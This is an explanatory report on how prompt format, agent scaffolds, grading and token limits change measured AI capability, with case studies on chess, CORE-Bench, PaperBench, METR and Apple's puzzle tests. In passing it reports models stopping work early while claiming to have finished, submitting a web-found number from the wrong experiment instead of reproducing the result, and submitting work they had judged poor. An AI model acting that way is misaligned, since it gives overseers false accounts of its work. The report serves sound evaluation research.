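*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a popular kind of video in which ChatGPT makes one illegal move after another. The joke was that it couldn't play chess. In *Playing chess with large language models* (22 September 2023), Carlini wrote that GPT-4 couldn't play a full game against him "without making a few illegal moves". Carlini, a casual player, had just lost to a different OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

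*Chess as a case study* argued that ChatGPT could play at a rating of around 1,000 with the right prompt. According to a note later added at the top, even this was too low, but the note's higher figure of 1,800 to 2,000 is for a different model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

### Continuing a game record

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in the week of Carlini's post. It was a completion model, which continues the text it receives. A chat model such as GPT-4 receives a series of messages, each labelled with its sender, and has extra training in replying as an assistant.

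Chess players write down games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), and the web is full of these records. To get a completion model to play, a program sends it the record so far and reads the next few characters as its move. This is a shortened version of a prompt from Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), with two moves for each side filled in:

```
[White "Carlsen, Magnus"]
[Black "Nepomniachtchi, Ian"]
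[Result "1-0"]
[WhiteElo "2885"]
[BlackElo "2812"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.
```

The lines at the top name the players, the result and the ratings. Below them, "e4" means White moved a pawn to e4, and "Nf3" means White moved a knight to f3. The model might continue with "Bb5", a bishop move. The program then adds the opponent's reply and sends the longer record back to the model.

Acher also tried this prompt on the chat models, but they tended to reply with explanations instead of moves. He therefore told them they were top grandmasters in a serious game and should answer in PGN, and he sent each move as a separate message.

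### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. The formula gives a player's expected score against an opponent, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

If a player rated 1,750 plays one rated 1,900, the difference is 150, and 150/400 is 0.375. Ten to the power of 0.375 is about 2.37, so the weaker player's expected score is 1/3.37, or about 0.30 per game. Over 100 games, that is about 30 points.

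Testers use the formula in reverse by having a model play opponents of known strength and finding the rating that best fits its results. A model that scores 32% rates about 130 points below its average opponent. For comparison, Magnus Carlsen, the world's strongest human player, has never reached 2,900, and the chess program Stockfish is above 3,500.

### Carlini's and Acher's games

Carlini connected gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to Lichess, a free chess site, and played a few dozen games against the model. After at least a few thousand moves, the model had not made an illegal one. He also tested it on several thousand tactical puzzles from real games. It found the winning move in one very hard puzzle, which required an apparent queen sacrifice, but failed some trivial ones.

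Acher, an academic who studies software, ran 878 games with four OpenAI models on a budget of $100. Most were against Stockfish, which he weakened to estimated ratings between 1,300 and 2,000. The ratings below count every game with an illegal move as a loss:

| Model | Format | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal move | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Game record | 439 | 16% | 1,696 |
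| GPT-4 | Chat | 94 | 32% | 1,305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 93% | – |
| text-davinci-003 | Game record | 52 | 98% | – |

About a quarter of the games in the first row used a higher randomness setting, which made the model play worse. With the setting at zero, its rating was 1,742. Acher's overall estimate is 1,750, give or take 50. GPT-4's rating is much less certain because it scored only 4.5 points in 94 games. By the Elo formula, one more win would have raised its rating by nearly 40 points.

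Most of the games behind the 16% did not involve a misplaced piece, so the figure conflicts less with Carlini's clean record than it seems to. In 49 of the 70, the model wrote "1-0", which ends a record when White has won. It was playing Black in all but one of these, usually in a hopeless position, so Acher considered whether it was resigning. His prompt may also have contributed, since its header already listed White as the winner. Some of the other errors were unfinished comments, or pawn promotions that didn't name the new piece. Excluding all of these, 1.4% of games still contained an illegal move. GPT-4's illegal moves, by contrast, were almost all real violations of the rules, and it made them about 25 times as often per move.

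Acher changed the player names and ratings in the header of the game-record prompt, and the model's rating rose only from 1,742 to 1,752. Some people had thought the model played well because the prompt named famous players.

Acher called his results the first solid evidence that training for chat makes a model worse at chess. But he was comparing two different models, GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and he prompted them differently. He also limited replies to five or six tokens, too few for GPT-4 to work through a position before moving, and his program sent GPT-4's own earlier moves back to it as if the user had played them. The games gave a reason to suspect that GPT-4 could play better, but confirming this would have required retesting the same model.

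### Dynomight's experiments

In November 2024, the anonymous blogger Dynomight had 13 models play Stockfish on its lowest setting. Dataconomy reports that Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, lost all 50 of its games, and that much larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B did little better. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well.

According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), every model got the same prompt, which told it to act as a grandmaster and choose its next move in standard notation. Dynomight's software stopped the open models from making illegal moves, but they still lost. The software gave OpenAI's models up to ten tries at a legal move and picked one at random if they all failed. The experiment therefore measured how good the moves were, not how often the models broke the rules.

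Rauno's *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, drew an objection about the prompt. Some of the open models were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Researchers normally test base models by giving them text to continue, but Dynomight gave them an instruction, so these models' results may also have been underestimates.

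Dynomight then tried to improve the chat models' play. Willison (2024) recounts in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that two changes to the prompt helped most: including three examples of a game position with a valid next move, and having the model repeat the whole game before giving its move. With both changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Listing the legal moves made play worse.

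This was the same-model comparison that Acher's games lacked, and it seems fair. Three examples show the model what kind of answer to give, but not what to play in a new position. Repeating the game adds no information, but it probably helps because the text just before the model's move is then an ordinary game record, as it would be for a completion model.

Dynomight also got better play from fine-tuning, though Willison found the results from prompting more convincing. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) reports on fine-tuning gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model that had broken the rules in 93% of Acher's games against Stockfish. The model learned to play much better when it received the game so far as one block of moves than when the moves alternated between user and assistant messages. A tester who had used only the second format would have recorded the lower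 result, even though testers often treat fine-tuning as the most thorough kind of elicitation.

### Chess data, chat training and tokens

Format can't be the whole explanation, because text-davinci-003, also a completion model, received the same game record as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games. A model must also have learned chess, and OpenAI seems to have taught some of its models more of it than other developers did. According to a December 2023 OpenAI paper quoted by Willison, GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN, all between players rated 1,800 or higher. Willison thought this explained why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess by then. OpenAI has not said whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on the same data, but its rating of about 1,750 would be consistent with that.

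The evidence on whether chat training damaged the models' chess ability is mixed. If it had destroyed that ability, a better prompt could not have restored so much of it in GPT-4o. Dynomight found no comparable gap between the base and chat versions of other developers' models, perhaps because neither version had much ability to lose. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, though a completion model, had also been trained to follow instructions. The most likely explanation is that the chat models still had the ability to play, but the conversation looked too little like the game records they were trained on.

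Small details of a prompt matter because of how models split text into tokens. A space usually belongs to the start of the token that follows it. If a prompt ends with "2.", the model can continue with a token that begins with a space, as it would in an ordinary game record. If the prompt ends with "2." and a space, that token no longer fits. Dynomight found that adding the space made the open models play far worse.

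Carlini had the opposite problem, an error caused by a missing space. In PGN, "O-O" means castling kingside and "O-O-O" means castling queenside. When an opponent castled kingside, the record ended in "O-O" with no space after it, and the model continued with "-O", changing its opponent's move instead of making its own. Carlini fixed this by adding a space only in that case.

### Memorised games or an internal board

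For the first few moves, the model may have been repeating games it had seen, but chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before. Carlini reports that the model still played remarkably well in positions that had never occurred online. Acher also started 73 games with ten random moves, which produced very strange positions, and the model completed 71 of the games without an illegal move.

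To play legally from a bare list of moves, a model has to keep track of where the pieces are. Adam Karvonen looked for signs of this in a much smaller model, with 50 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). He trained it only to predict the next character in the records of five million games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After one day of training on four gaming graphics cards, it played at a rating of about 1,300.

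Karvonen then trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. They were right for 99.2% of squares, so the model must have been computing something close to a board. But with 64 squares, a 0.8% error rate averages about one wrong square in every two positions. The probes may have got the entire board right in as few as half of all positions, and one misplaced piece can cause an illegal move. Some of those errors could come from the probes rather than the model.

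The record of earlier moves still affects play, even when the position on the board is the same. Carlini used a program to find absurd but legal games that led to the same positions as a set of chess puzzles. With these histories, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did only half as well on the puzzles. He suggests that the model may have predicted beginners' moves because the games looked like beginners' play, or that the odd moves may have made it lose track of the pieces.

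In another game, Carlini opened with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model replied with the same terrible move, as people usually do. Carlini concluded that the model was predicting a likely game record rather than playing to win. If so, even the game-record format can understate how well a model could play, because a weak or silly opponent makes weak replies more likely.

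### LLM Chess and the random player

Later tests mostly returned to conversation. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play Black through a dialogue in which they could ask to see the board, ask for the legal moves or make a move. Each turn started a new conversation with no record of earlier moves, because in principle the current position is enough to choose a good move. The first opponent picked its moves at random.

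After none of the chat models won a game in an early version, Saplin had reported that language models "cannot actually play chess or progress towards a victory". In the 2025 paper, 29 models without special training in reasoning checkmated the random player in 0.7% of games on average. They lost 72% of games by failing to follow the instructions, for instance by giving three invalid replies in a row. GPT-4o was among the best of them, drawing 90% of its games and winning 3.3%.

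The older games suggest that much of this failure came from the format. In Acher's tests, GPT-4 made an illegal move in 26 of 85 games against a random player, but it scored 58.5 of a possible 59 points in the rest. The completion model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, won 44 of the 45 games it finished legally. Both models had the full list of moves. Saplin had wondered whether the full record would help, but Kolasani and colleagues tested this only on two reasoning models, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, which needed it less because they could work out a move from the board.

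For the same two models, Kolasani and colleagues changed other parts of the setup. The scores are the share of points won over 30 games against the random player:

| Setup | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Previous moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Board and legal moves supplied, no need to ask | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board written in FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| No list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |

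FEN, or Forsyth–Edwards Notation, describes a position in a single line of text, while the standard setup drew the board with chess symbols. With 30 games per setup, differences of a few points are not meaningful, but o4-mini's gain of more than 20 points from FEN is probably real. No single format was best for both models. The list of legal moves was important for Grok 3 Mini, but o4-mini seems to have done better without it, as the chat models had in Dynomight's experiment.

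Kolasani and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning lacks robustness, and they think earlier reports of good play often relied on idealised prompts. Their view is reasonable if the aim is to test how well a model follows a protocol while it plays, which matters for agents, but the scores are a poor measure of chess skill. The paper's highest rating, 758 for o3 at low reasoning effort, came from games against a chess engine played through the same dialogue.

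Training can also teach a model to play from a position instead of a record of the game's moves. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on positions in FEN paired with good moves, and it reached an Elo rating of 1,788 against Stockfish. Because this was new chess training, the result doesn't show what the model could do before.

### Ratings of current models

By 2026, reasoning models could play respectable chess in conversation. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists the April standings for two versions of a chess leaderboard, one for continuing a game and one for reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro led the first with 1,810 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led the second with 1,869. The top scores in the two formats no longer seem far apart, but they belong to different models, so the 59-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of format.

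Tests still disagree widely about how well models play. *ChessBench* (2026), a July summary by Anthropic's Claude, describes leading models' results as novice-level. It also reports that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%, and takes this as proof that the model can't keep track of the board. That may be part of the problem, but copying any move from the list would have been legal, so the 27% of moves that were still illegal must have another cause, such as the answer format.

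*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* puts current models well above novice level. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked eleventh with a Lichess rating of 1,996, which the site converts to roughly 1,763 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1,867 after only 11 games, with a plausible range of 1,637 to 2,098. The choice of opponents may explain part of the disagreement with *ChessBench*. According to the notes to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard, Elo ratings from different pools of players are not comparable.

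For the same reason, nobody can say exactly how GPT-6 Astra compares with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which Acher rated at 1,750 three years earlier. Astra is much better at most other things but may be only about as good at chess. It could play better with a different prompt, but the ranking doesn't test that.

Illegal moves are now rare but still occur. In *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, Acher found a four-move sequence that led both versions of GPT-5 to make an illegal move. Because he had searched for such a sequence, the result shows that the weakness existed but not that it was common. In the Lichess-based ranking, 99.5% of GPT-6 Astra's moves are legal. If the illegal ones are spread evenly, the model still attempts an illegal move in about one in five 50-move games.

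## Scientific reproduction tasks run with unsuitable agent software

An agent's results can depend as heavily on its scaffold as a model's play in the chess tests depended on the prompt format. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42% of scientific reproduction tasks with one scaffold and 78% with another. Corrections to the grading then raised the higher score to 95%.

### CORE-Bench

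*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents can reproduce published research by rerunning a paper's code on its data and getting the same results. People often fail at this because old code may need particular versions of other software that the paper's authors never recorded. The Princeton team chose 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science and kept 45 for testing.

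At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the code, the data and a short file of instructions. It has to install the required software, work out which command to run, run it and answer questions about the output. For example, it might have to report a neural network's accuracy after ten rounds of training or a correlation shown in a plot. The agent solves a task only if it answers every question correctly.

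In 2024, GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the hard tasks with AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold. It solved 21.5% with CORE-Agent, a version of AutoGPT that Siegel and colleagues had spent a few days adapting to the benchmark. Their changes included a check that the agent had saved its answers in a file with the right labels, and hints such as to identify and install the necessary packages before running the code. They expected stronger models to need fewer such changes.

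### One scaffold for every model

CORE-Bench later became part of the Princeton group's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare models on nine agent benchmarks, but found that earlier testers had used the same scaffold for four or more of these models on only two of the nine. If every developer tests its own model with its own scaffold, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better scaffold.

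HAL therefore ran all models with the same scaffolds. On CORE-Bench these were CORE-Agent and a generalist scaffold that also worked on other benchmarks. CORE-Agent did better in 9 of 12 comparisons, so it seemed a sensible standard. But results on a web-browsing benchmark already suggested a problem, because Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another.

### From 42% to 95%

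In late November 2025, HAL published a score of 42% (19 of 45 tasks) for Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent. The model scored 33% with the generalist scaffold, according to HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Carlini, the researcher who had played chess against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, then told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code. The team spent three days checking this. On December 3, Kapoor (2025) reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the model had solved 35 tasks (78%) with Claude Code under the original automatic grading.

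Carlini had also found faults in the grading. The HAL team read Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks and marked them all correct. It removed a ninth task, which nobody could solve any more because a dataset had disappeared from the web. The score rose to 95%, with two failures in 44 tasks. (That makes 42 successes, seven more than before, although the team regraded eight tasks. The announcement doesn't explain the difference.)

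Of the rise from 42% to 95%, the scaffold thus accounts for 16 tasks and the grading for a net seven. HAL's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually checked score only for the Claude Code run. If the CORE-Agent run had also gained all eight regraded tasks, it would have scored 27 of 44, or 61%, still 34 points below the Claude Code run. The Claude Code run was also cheaper, at $87 compared with $169 for the CORE-Agent run, according to the leaderboard.

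Carlini worked at Anthropic, which makes both the model and Claude Code, so the company had an interest in the higher score. But HAL's team validated the result, and the same automatic grader produced both the 42% and the 78%.

### Why the grader rejected correct numbers

Some programs give slightly different results each time they run. To allow for this, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accepted any number within the 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the next result 19 times out of 20. For n runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the interval is:

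m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

With three runs, t is 4.30, so the interval extends about five standard deviations in each direction. If the runs give 70, 71 and 72, the standard deviation is 1 and the grader accepts anything from about 66 to 76. If all three runs agree, the standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. In Anthropic's example, the reference answer was 96.124991… and the grader rejected 96.12. Only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions had answers that varied between runs, so the grader allowed no error on the rest.

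Other correct answers were marked wrong because a question had more than one correct answer. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about an accuracy figure from another paper, whose code writes the full figure to a text file and shows a rounded one in a plot. The answer key had the rounded figure, so an agent that copied the full one failed. For another task, the three original runs had given the same answer by chance. When several agents got it wrong without any visible mistake, the team ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied.

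Kapoor points out that such faults are hard to notice while agents are weak. The best agents of 2024 solved about 20% of the tasks and often got stuck installing software, so they rarely got far enough to have a correct answer rejected.

Nadgir and colleagues eventually found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. They also found 20 tasks, four of them among those 15, that an agent could answer without reproducing anything. In one, the agent had to give the label of the blue line in a plot, which it could guess from the plotting software's default colour order. The team removed or repaired the affected tasks and added ten new ones to make a 39-task version, CORE-Bench v1.1. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 89.7% on it, which suggests that shortcuts had not inflated the 95% score by much.

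Even a perfect score would not mean that agents can reproduce any paper. All the papers came from CodeOcean, a site that hosts runnable research code, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this as a bias towards projects that already work. Nadgir and colleagues tried to reproduce 20 other papers without first confirming that the code worked. In 19 of 25 sessions, GPT-5.4 needed no human help after the initial setup. Researchers working without AI took about twice as long. The study was small, its five participants were also its authors, and they had no independently verified answers for comparison.

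### The gap depends on the model

Kapoor gives scores for four Claude models with each scaffold, all under the original grading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 appeared worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, with CORE-Agent, but with Claude Code it solved 16 more tasks than Opus 4.1 did. HAL had adopted a standard scaffold to compare models fairly, but here the scaffold probably led it to rank the two models in the wrong order.

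Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. Each score comes from a single run on 45 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 7 points. Opus 4.1's advantage with CORE-Agent is four tasks, and at a higher reasoning setting it scored no more than 42% with either of HAL's scaffolds. Only Opus 4.5's gap is clearly too large to be chance. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that models rank in mostly the same order on CORE-Bench Hard across scaffolds. Even when average agreement is high, though, the error for one model can be large.

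Kapoor suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. The team tested neither hypothesis, though it could have tested the second simply by deleting the instructions from CORE-Agent and running Opus 4.5 again.

Nadgir and colleagues' later results on the corrected benchmark don't fit either hypothesis neatly. OpenCode, in the middle column, is an open-source scaffold, and the last column shows Claude Code for the Claude models and OpenAI's Codex CLI for GPT-5.4:

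| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

Opus 4.6 scored 100% with CORE-Agent's instructions, which is evidence that they don't hold back stronger models in general. The gap between Opus 4.5's scores with CORE-Agent and Claude Code shrank from 36 points to 8, although the tasks and grading had changed too. The time limits also favoured CORE-Agent, which had five hours per task while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. Five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts, and in one of them Opus 4.6 had already computed the right answer.

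GPT-5.4's score of 51.3% would be a serious underestimate if CORE-Agent were still the only scaffold in use. The run logs show the causes of some of its failures. In one task, the links to the paper's data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. Instead of repairing the links, GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6, also with CORE-Agent, replaced the broken links and solved the task. GPT-5.4 solved it too with Codex CLI, where it ran the code and fixed an unrelated crash.

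GPT-5.4 also read its answer from an image of a plot in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% of its Codex CLI runs. Across all agents, reading a plot worked well when the paper's code had run properly, but gave the right answer only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code.

Accuracy can differ between versions of the same scaffold, so the scaffold's name alone doesn't fully describe the setup. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one version of Codex CLI than with a later one. With the later version, the model ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much.

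### PaperBench and the option to stop

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is harder than CORE-Bench because agents don't get the original code. They had up to 12 hours to replicate each of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A language model then marked their work against a detailed list of requirements and gave credit for partial success.

The main scaffold, BasicAgent, let a model stop whenever it chose. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, claiming that it had finished or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues therefore built IterativeAgent, which removes the option to stop and prompts the model to work in small steps. These were the average scores for the three models they tried with both:

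| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The experiment shows that the same change of agent software can correct an underestimate of one model's capability and cause an underestimate of another's. IterativeAgent both prevented early stopping and used different prompts, and Starace and colleagues didn't test these changes separately. They suspect that the prompts suited OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have beaten o1's 24.4% with a version of BasicAgent changed only to prevent early stopping. Raising o1's time limit from 12 to 36 hours increased its score only to 26.0%.

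Starace and colleagues said they did not regard their results as the upper limit of what these models could do. Their abstract gives 21.0% as the best agent's score, even though o1 reached 24.4% with the second scaffold.

### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

The CORE-Bench case might suggest that independent testers should use the developers' own products. Nikola Jurkovic of METR tested this idea in *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Critics had doubted whether METR's relatively plain scaffolds could elicit a model's best performance.

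Jurkovic ran Opus 4.5 with two scaffolds, Claude Code and METR's version of ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. GPT-5 ran with Codex and with Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate several actions before the agent carries out the best one. Jurkovic then resampled the results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what would be expected if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors METR's scaffold but is not statistically significant.

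A faulty setup could have hidden an advantage, so Jurkovic looked for tasks on which the products did unusually badly. In some, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and these runs were rescored. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens with Claude Code barely changed the estimate. METR's adaptation of the two products was still rough, and Jurkovic did not test GPT-5-Codex, which might be better suited to Codex.

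Claude Code and Codex are mainly products for people who check the work as it progresses, while METR's agents work without a user. With Codex, GPT-5 often ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 sometimes found late in a plan that its solution was poor but submitted it anyway.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a 2026 forum post, describes the result as surprising, and its writer had not known that METR had tested the two products. But the result doesn't contradict the one from CORE-Bench. Both comparisons involved Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, but they used different tasks and compared Claude Code with different scaffolds. Since a simple loop could match Claude Code on METR's tasks, the 42% on CORE-Bench probably reflects a poor fit between Opus 4.5 and CORE-Agent more than any special strength of Claude Code. METR's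 preliminary measurements had favoured ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, so it compared each product with the better of its own two scaffolds for that model.

### Comparability and accuracy

Kapoor said the HAL team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely connected, so one scaffold could serve every model. After the Opus 4.5 result, the team considered choosing scaffolds to suit particular models. That would bring scores closer to what each model can do, but a model's lead might then reflect how much work went into its scaffold. Developers have an advantage because they can train a model to work with their own software. Kapoor therefore wants them to name the scaffold whenever they publish a score.

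Several studies suggest that using a standard scaffold usually lowers accuracy only slightly on programming tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models with three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, and the model explained 2.7%. If agents solve about half the tasks, these shares correspond to typical score differences of about 3 and 8 points. One model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the other two. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found score gaps of at most 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, but up to a 40-fold difference in the tokens used per solved task.

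Some reported scaffold effects are also partly noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching scaffolds changed GPT-4o's score by four tasks out of 15, while repeating one Claude Sonnet run with identical settings changed the score by two.

An average effect of a few points can hide a much larger effect on one model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that HAL's own results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified include differences of nearly 48 points for a single model. HAL could not have recognised from the score alone that Opus 4.5's 42% reflected a poor match between the model and the agent software, because the score looked ordinary among the other results.

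*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing each model with several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. ARC Prize does something similar when it publishes a score with its Standard setup alongside one with the developer's memory features. Testing with several scaffolds is expensive. A single run of Opus 4.1 on CORE-Bench Hard cost more than $300 with either CORE-Agent or Claude Code, and HAL skipped that model on a web-browsing benchmark because it expected the run to cost about $20,000.

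Testing several scaffolds can also lead to scores that are too high. Nadgir and colleagues calculated that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would each score 100% on the corrected CORE-Bench if someone picked the best of three scaffolds for every task. Each model could therefore solve every task, but picking the best of the three attempts requires the answer key, which a scientist trying to reproduce an unfamiliar paper doesn't have.

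## Limits on output length, running time and hardware

An agent with suitable software can still fail because it runs out of tokens, time or memory. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models broke down completely on harder puzzles. Critics replied that the test had not allowed the models enough tokens to write out their answers, which was true for some of the results. Later measurements show that these limits greatly affect performance on long hacking tasks but hardly matter on some other tests.

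### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

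The models had to list every move without running any code, and a simulator checked each move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers from each model at every puzzle size.

The accuracy of all the reasoning models fell as the puzzles grew and then dropped to nearly zero, at around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although they had used only a small part of their allowance. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

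### Lawsen's rebuttal

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month that the collapse came mainly from the test's design. Claude Opus wrote most of the paper.

Lawsen's main argument is about the length of the answers. To move n disks, a player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which comes to 2ⁿ − 1 moves in all. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the answers have these lengths:

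| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens could list the moves for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 12 disks but not 13. The original experiments included puzzles with more than 12 disks, so the models could not have solved the largest ones, however well they reasoned.

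Shojaee and colleagues included some River Crossing puzzles that cannot be solved and counted failures on them against the models. If the boat holds three people, there is no solution for six or more pairs.

Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. The models wrote it with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact success rate and says the budget allowed too few trials for firm statistics. Only one of the four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was also in Apple's test.

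### Mistakes far below the limit

The length of the answer can't explain the collapse at eight disks, because 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. The first version of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain the collapse because it assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at each step of its reasoning, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at seven disks. Lawsen corrected the calculation after readers pointed out that models don't do this.

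The corrected comment argues instead that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. One model stopped with the words "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying afterwards that the comment was meant as satire, but adds that it identified real problems in Apple's paper.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made wrong moves early on. The first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. A model that had merely stopped writing would have left an incomplete list of correct moves.

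Another possible explanation, that rare slips added up over a long answer, doesn't fit how early the mistakes came. Small error rates do add up, since a model that gets 99.99% of its tokens right will write 10,000 of them without a mistake only 37% of the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If it succeeded 95% of the time and its error rate per move stayed the same on larger puzzles, it would solve eight disks about 66% of the time, and when it failed, its first mistake would come on average a little before the middle. The actual mistakes came much earlier, so larger puzzles must have made the individual moves harder.

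The impossible River Crossing puzzles don't explain much of the collapse either. The revised paper leaves them out, and the models mostly failed on puzzles with three or more pairs. The three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves to solve.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test whether long answers were the problem, they asked for a fixed number of moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

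On River Crossing, however, Gemini solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people. A solution for 100 pairs takes about 200 crossings, but it is repetitive, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three were much harder for Gemini, because very few sequences of crossings work. Its success on the longer puzzles shows that a long answer alone doesn't necessarily make a reasoning model fail. It doesn't show that Apple underestimated the models it tested, since Gemini wasn't one of them.

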